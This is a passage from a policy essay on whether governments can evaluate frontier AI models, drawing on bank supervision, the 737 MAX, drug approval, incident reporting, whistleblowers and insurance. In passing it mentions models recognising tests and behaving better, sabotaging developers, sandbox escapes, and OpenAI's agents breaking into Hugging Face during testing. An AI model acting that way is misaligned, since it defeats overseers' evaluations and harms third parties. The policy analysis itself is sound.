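But the bill could also hold verifiers to a standard they can't yet reach. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. If a lab hid the problem by deceiving the verifier, the verifier could lose its licence, even though only an AAL-4 audit could rule out such deception.

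## Should regulation assume that government will match the labs?

Regulation should not assume this yet. No government can currently test a model as well as its developer can, and a rule that relies on one doing so would protect people less than they think. Governments can probably learn to check important claims about frontier models, but they have to start funding that work before an emergency. A few rules, such as incident reporting requirements and whistleblower protection, require less knowledge, though regulators would still need people who understand what a lab tells them.

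### Why government might catch up

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and its solutions included proofs that anyone can verify by computer in minutes. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) cites this as an example of verification that works. Taylor has relevant experience, having helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023, but also has a commercial interest as the current head of an AI company that aims to produce trustworthy results.

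Safety claims are rarely that precise. An evaluator can confirm that a jailbreak works by trying it, but would have to search everything a user might type to confirm that none exists. Taylor also thinks verification lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can check is growing. A government can therefore hope to check some claims with little effort, especially claims about what a lab did, but it can't expect to check so easily whether a model is safe.

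A law can also give officials access that labs wouldn't volunteer. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Over time, regulators with access also learn what to look for. According to Stein, Gandhi and colleagues in *Public vs Private Bodies*, public bodies in aviation and healthcare learned enough from years of access to write standard guidelines, which private auditors could then apply.

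To use a right to demand documents, officials have to know what to ask for, and a company that learns something awkward may keep quiet about it. Stein and colleagues cite as examples oil companies' research on climate change and the information that Enron's auditors withheld. That right is more useful to a regulator who has someone inside the company, or an employee willing to say which documents matter.

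The money is the easiest part to defend. Representative Obernolte's long-term figure for CAISI, $100 million a year, is less than 1% of Anthropic's operating expenses last year. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for AI that could transform society. In their view, even a measure with only a 5% chance of helping is worth paying for.

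That argument would justify nearly any project with a small chance of success, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Hiring skilled staff also takes time even with funding, as METR has found. Winter and Bullock suggest ways to address this, including a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Labs could pay some of the cost. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a lab-funded standards body that would test models the labs volunteered. Taylor objects that this would put the testing inside the institutions being tested. A compulsory fee paid to a government agency would avoid much of the problem, since a lab couldn't stop paying after a bad result.

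The most convincing argument for acting now is that capacity takes years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write adaptable legal powers. Winter and Bullock expect that a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late. An unprepared government may also have to improvise, as American officials did when they blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026.

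People with quite different politics accept this argument. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, supported expanding CAISI's capacity. LawAI (2026) reported that Germany decided in the same month to set up its own AI Security Institute.

Some critics fear that officials with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously enough to leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can abuse such powers. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. This only partly answers the concern, because those politicians might misuse the agencies themselves. Still, giving an agency a team that is good at testing models is much less dangerous than giving it the power to seize them.

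Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, a position that Bullock (2026) repeated in July. That is a good reason to fund CAISI, but not to pass a law that would work only if CAISI were already several times as capable.

### Why it might not

The labs may speed up faster than a public body can follow. They already use AI to help build its successors, and Leicht expects industry to pull further ahead of government, whether this leads to runaway acceleration or only makes routine work faster. Even if AI safety were going well, Leicht would want officials to have some insight into the labs and some ability to stop them. But Leicht thinks the US government lacks the talent to oversee the labs directly, and that organisations like METR should therefore do it.

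Building expertise inside government also requires guessing which agency will run AI policy. Congress could give CAISI hundreds of staff, only for security officials to take over AI policy and ignore them. Outside evaluators can work for whichever agency is in charge. The argument seems right about Washington, where CAISI had little say in the main decisions of 2026, but it's less convincing about Britain, where the government listens to UK AISI. Someone in government would also have to oversee the evaluators, which Leicht calls an open problem, though an easier one than overseeing a training run.

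Experts leave for the labs and take their knowledge of past tests and what went wrong with them. Higher pay would help. Leicht adds that giving outside evaluators a formal role would show researchers that they can have as much influence at one as on a lab's safety team. Neither change would stop a lab from outbidding an evaluator for a particular person, so any plan has to allow for steady staff losses.

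Each training run produces knowledge that only the lab has. A government that fully understood this year's models would still have a lot to learn about next year's. Some of its knowledge would carry over, because the principles of a fair test and the signs that someone has hidden a result change more slowly than the models do.

The most serious objection is that a rule can do harm if it takes effect before the government can test models properly. If an agency approves models it can't properly test, customers may trust the approval, and companies can point to it when something goes wrong. The American AI Security Act would let labs deploy models whose reviews ran late. Unless the agency announced which reviews it had finished, outsiders couldn't tell whether a deployed model had passed.

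An agency could reduce this problem by publishing what it tested, what it didn't and when its conclusion expires. Some readers would still remember only that the government approved the model. People can also be misled when there is no rule, because they rely on the lab's own assurances, but they at least know that those assurances come from the lab.

### What happens when needs outgrow capacity

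A small model shows why growth matters more than the starting budget:

share covered after t years = starting share × (growth in capacity ÷ growth in needs)^t

Suppose that testing frontier models thoroughly would take 100 units of work this year and a government can do 40. If the work needed quadruples each year while the government's capacity doubles, the share the government can cover halves every year.

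Now suppose it checks only five important claims, which take 20 units of work this year. The result depends on how fast those claims get harder to check:

| Year | Government capacity | Work to test everything | Share covered | Five claims, cost doubling yearly | Five claims, cost quadrupling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 20 (all covered) | 20 (all covered) |
| 1 | 80 | 400 | 20% | 40 (all covered) | 80 (all covered) |
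| 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 10% | 80 (all covered) | 320 (half covered) |
| 3 | 320 | 6,400 | 5% | 160 (all covered) | 1,280 (a quarter covered) |

Checking fewer claims lets the government keep up only if the cost of checking them grows no faster than its capacity. That might be true of the claim that a lab ran the tests it described, because AI tools can search the records and the question stays the same. It probably isn't true of the claim that a model would not sabotage its developer, because more capable models are harder to test for this. With costs quadrupling, checking fewer claims gives the government only one more year in which it can do all the required checks.

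Narrowing what the government checks also leaves the rest of the work undone. In the version where costs double, the government always checks its five claims, but their share of the total work falls from 20% to 2.5%. Someone has to keep choosing those claims well.

If coverage halves every year, a one-off doubling of CAISI's appropriation to $20 million would delay the decline by one year. A tenfold increase to $100 million would delay it by 3.3 years (log₂ 10), assuming CAISI could do ten times as much work with the money. Steady growth would therefore be worth more than a single large grant.

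The growth rates are invented, but a fourfold rise in needs is within the range UK AISI's results imply for tokens on the hardest tasks. However, tokens are one of the cheaper parts of an evaluation, and AI tools can save staff time, so total needs may grow more slowly. But doubling capacity every year is also optimistic, given CAISI's flat appropriation. The gap would widen under most realistic assumptions about current budgets, but nobody has measured how fast.

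### What nine other industries suggest about staffing

In 2024, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to work out who should audit frontier AI. Governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks are large or uncertain, checking is expensive, the information is sensitive, and a few companies dominate the market. Private auditors do more when the risks are well understood and there are many companies to check.

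They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in critical-risk tests that require deep access to a model. Private auditors could handle reviews of governance, some security work and standard benchmarks under government oversight. They estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat.

The longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), shows where that estimate comes from. It counts the public staff involved in auditing each industry, then scales the number to an American AI industry worth $25 billion:

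| Industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Telecoms devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

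Even among the three industries with the most public involvement, the scaled figures range from 100 to 2,000, so "hundreds" is a rough guess. The method also ties staff to revenue, so an AI industry with four times the revenue would need four times as many auditors, even if it still consisted of the same few labs. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry's size may not match its need for audits.

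They also describe how regimes work now but don't measure how well those regimes work. Aviation is one of their models for close public involvement, yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX. It is therefore useful to check the staffing figures against individual failures.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is the closest existing model for evaluators who work inside the labs. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) called it unique in American regulation because dedicated government staff enforce laws and rules and also examine banks periodically or continuously. These staff have legal powers and access to confidential information, but they failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $212 billion in assets.

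When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unaddressed warnings from its examiners, triple the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). But the examiners had missed or underestimated some of the most important problems and were slow to act on others. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

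The bank's growth was a large part of the problem. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and in March 2021 the Federal Reserve replaced a supervisory team of about eight people with one of 20. The new team needed considerable time to make its first assessments, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that the good ratings the team inherited made downgrades harder. One standard measure made the bank's deposits look stable even though they were in large uninsured accounts. An AI benchmark that is no longer informative can mislead evaluators in much the same way.

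The Federal Reserve had also let its overall capacity fall behind. From 2016 to 2022, banking assets grew by 37% while its supervisory staff shrank by 3%, according to the Federal Reserve. Each supervisor therefore had about 41% more assets to cover. A review by Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the Fed's inspector general, likewise found that supervision hadn't kept up with the bank's growth and complexity. The federal examiners at Signature Bank were so short-staffed that they finished some reviews late and never did others, JD Supra reported.

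This supports the case for hiring early, since the larger team arrived only after the bank had outgrown the smaller one. It also shows that extra examiners aren't enough if nobody acts on what they find. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. An AI regulator could easily face the same pressure.

Supervising AI labs differs from supervising banks in some important ways. Rising interest rates are a familiar danger, and examiners can calculate how much they reduce the value of a bank's bonds, but nobody can calculate with similar confidence the chance that a model will sabotage its developer. The authorities can also close a failed bank, but they can't retrieve a model's weights once thieves have copied them. However, the US has thousands of banks and only a few frontier labs, so it could afford far more examiners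 for each lab than for each bank.

In a Federal Reserve document, Michael Barr, who led the review, concluded that supervisors should be humble about their ability to spot new risks, and that banks should hold more capital to absorb losses from any source. Capital helps even when the regulator has misunderstood the danger. AI has no single equivalent, but strong isolation for test environments and good security around the model weights come closest because they limit the damage from several kinds of failure at once.

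### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their own company's designs (Los Angeles Times, *House bill takes aim at FAA's delegation of oversight to Boeing*, 2020). This helps a regulator that has fewer engineers than the companies it oversees, but it also makes the regulator depend on the manufacturer to point out what needs attention.

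One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could respond to a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing hadn't classified MCAS as critical to safety, and House committee investigators concluded that the company wanted to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America.

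A large agency can still have too few people overseeing an important company, as the FAA evidently did with Boeing. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 public auditing staff in American aviation, but the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, took this as clear evidence that the regulations were flawed. It blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and a regulator that had grown too close to Boeing. The aircraft's certificate was valid, but it gave passengers false assurance because the FAA had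 misunderstood one of the aircraft's most important systems.

An expert committee set up by the transportation secretary disagreed about the remedy. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reported the committee's warning that radical changes could lose the collaboration and expertise behind decades of improving safety. That warning is fair for routine parts, but delegation is riskier when the company also decides whether something is new enough to need a close look, as frontier labs often do for their own models.

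Aviation regulators have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Engineers understand why aircraft fly, and the 737 family had been in production for half a century. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, long enough for a lab releasing a model every 38 days to release about 13. Authorities could also ground every MAX, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Still, METR doesn't work for Anthropic the way Boeing's delegated engineers worked for Boeing, so outside evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in the FAA's system.

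### Drug approval and the duty to prove safety

Drug regulation gives most of the work to the company. Before selling a new drug in the US, the manufacturer has to run trials and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is effective and safe enough for its intended use. The FDA's reviewers have to recognise a badly designed trial, but they don't have to be able to invent the drug. They can refuse approval if the evidence is weak.

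A similar duty on AI labs to prove safety would reduce the amount of testing that government had to do itself. It would also change who bears the risk when nobody knows whether a model is safe. At present a lab can release such a model unless someone stops it. Under the duty, the lab would have to wait until it had shown that the model was safe.

UK AISI did not retest GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. If OpenAI had been required to prove that they worked, the lack of a retest would have counted against releasing the model.

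The regulator would still need technical expertise. According to Stein and colleagues, more than 70% of the people on the FDA's auditing teams for medical devices (not drugs) are technical specialists. An AI regulator would have to notice when a lab had allowed the model too few tokens, failed to draw out its full abilities or used a test that it recognised. That requires less than building the model or repeating every test, but far more than checking documents.

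AI also lacks an equivalent of the clinical trial. A drug company can give half of its patients a placebo and compare how many recover in each group. A lab can't run a trial that counts catastrophes, and a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Drug approval covers a fixed chemical, whereas labs keep changing their models and the software around them.

Winter and Bullock object that a strict duty to prove safety would ban transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and that this could cause more harm than it prevented, partly because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. They are probably right that requiring general proof of safety would amount to a ban, because evaluators don't yet know how to provide it. People who want a ban might consider that an advantage, but they should argue for a ban openly.

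A narrower duty is more practical, such as requiring a lab to show that people without training can't use its model to make a particular pathogen. But even if none of 100 novices succeeds in a safe version of the task, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which may be too high for a model that millions of people use. A regulator who understood this could ask for a larger study.

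Government could also start by setting requirements for what it buys. Taylor wants federal agencies to require suppliers to show which limits they checked and how, using evidence from public tests. The US has used a similar approach for cryptographic products since 1995. Only suppliers that wanted government business would have to comply, so the burden would be lighter than if every model needed a licence.

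Taylor answers the worry that adversaries would see the tests by pointing out that cryptographic standards are public too. The comparison only partly works, because a model can learn the answers to a published test during training, while a good cipher stays secure after everyone has read the algorithm. An agency could publish its methods but keep the questions secret.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

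A regulator needs less skill to receive a report of an accident than to predict one. Kolt and colleagues want labs to report near misses and dangerous abilities as well as actual harm, because a lab can learn from a failure that hurt nobody. Under their proposal, commercially sensitive details of training would go only to government, while information about risks would go to independent experts and other labs. Only labs that contributed reports would receive them, which would give each lab a reason to take part.

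The recipients must still be able to protect the information, understand it and respond. Kolt and colleagues call this a new "muscle" for governments. An official might have to decide whether 20 minor sandbox escapes are unrelated accidents or signs of one serious fault. That requires an experienced engineer but not a team that can match the lab.

Reporting needn't be expensive for companies. According to Winter and Bullock, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have had about five companies each email the government every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

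The larger weakness is that labs report on themselves, and sometimes they don't know what has happened. Taylor notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Regulators should therefore also take reports from victims and compare them with the labs' own.

A lab may also decide that staying silent about an incident is cheaper than reporting it. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting would cost the lab $50 million in lost sales. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that it is found out, loses the same $50 million and pays a fine. The fine would have to exceed $450 million for silence to cost more on average than reporting. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent, though being caught in a cover-up would also damage the lab's reputation, which this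 example leaves out.

Whistleblowers can change that calculation even if the government's technical skill doesn't improve. If they raised the chance of discovery to 90%, a fine of about $6 million would be enough. They can also tell officials which records to request and explain what the records mean.

Current protections for whistleblowers have gaps, according to Winter and Bullock. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing those risks. To be protected, an engineer on another team who came across a danger might have to show that the lab had broken a law. In the EU, people who report a danger generally aren't protected unless it involves a breach of EU law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect people who tell the US government about "substantial and specific"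 dangers even if the lab had acted legally.

Whistleblower protections could expose labs to some frivolous lawsuits, and an employee might use a broad law as cover for taking trade secrets. Having a secure government office receive disclosures would limit the second problem. Whistleblowers also can't replace testing, because they can report only what someone at the lab has noticed.

### Liability and insurance

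Under liability law, a court can look at what happened after a model causes harm and decide whether the lab should pay, so the government doesn't have to predict the harm in advance. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over records. But a judge still needs experts to explain what the lab could reasonably have foreseen, and many of the people who know that best work for the labs.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. If a lab could pay at most $300 billion, a $300 billion disaster and a $3 trillion one would cost it the same, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make it more careful about the larger one. Payment also doesn't help much after a catastrophe that kills a great many people.

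Compulsory insurance would bring in a private company with its own reasons to check the lab. The regulator would only have to confirm that the policy covered the right risks and that the insurer could pay. But the insurer would need to know the risk to set a price. On a policy that pays out $10 billion, the expected yearly loss is $10 million if the yearly chance of a claim is 0.1%, and $100 million if it is 1%. Current tests can't reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, and insurers have no long record of AI disasters.

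Insurers might respond by charging high premiums or excluding the worst risks. Those premiums would burden small developers more than large ones, unless the rule applied only to frontier labs. Insurance could still improve ordinary precautions, such as security and record-keeping, which insurers already know how to assess in other businesses.

### Slower releases

A minimum gap between major releases would take the least technical knowledge to enforce, because a regulator would mostly need to check release dates. At the pace of mid-2026, an evaluator that spent 28 days on every release from two labs would usually have to run two evaluations at once. If each lab released a model every 90 days, the same evaluator would need 56 days out of 90 and could evaluate one model at a time.

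The regulator would still have to decide what counts as a major release. Simple definitions go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want an agency to be able to update such definitions, which requires staff who follow the technology.

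Slower releases would make people wait longer for useful models, including ones that help defenders find and fix security flaws, and foreign competitors might not wait. A rule that covered every American lab would at least stop them from gaining on one another by skipping checks, but it couldn't bind Chinese labs.

A gap between releases also doesn't slow the work inside a lab. If the lab kept training and using better models while the public waited, outsiders could end up further behind. The wait would help only if evaluators could work with the new model during the delay and someone had the authority to extend it if they found a serious fault.
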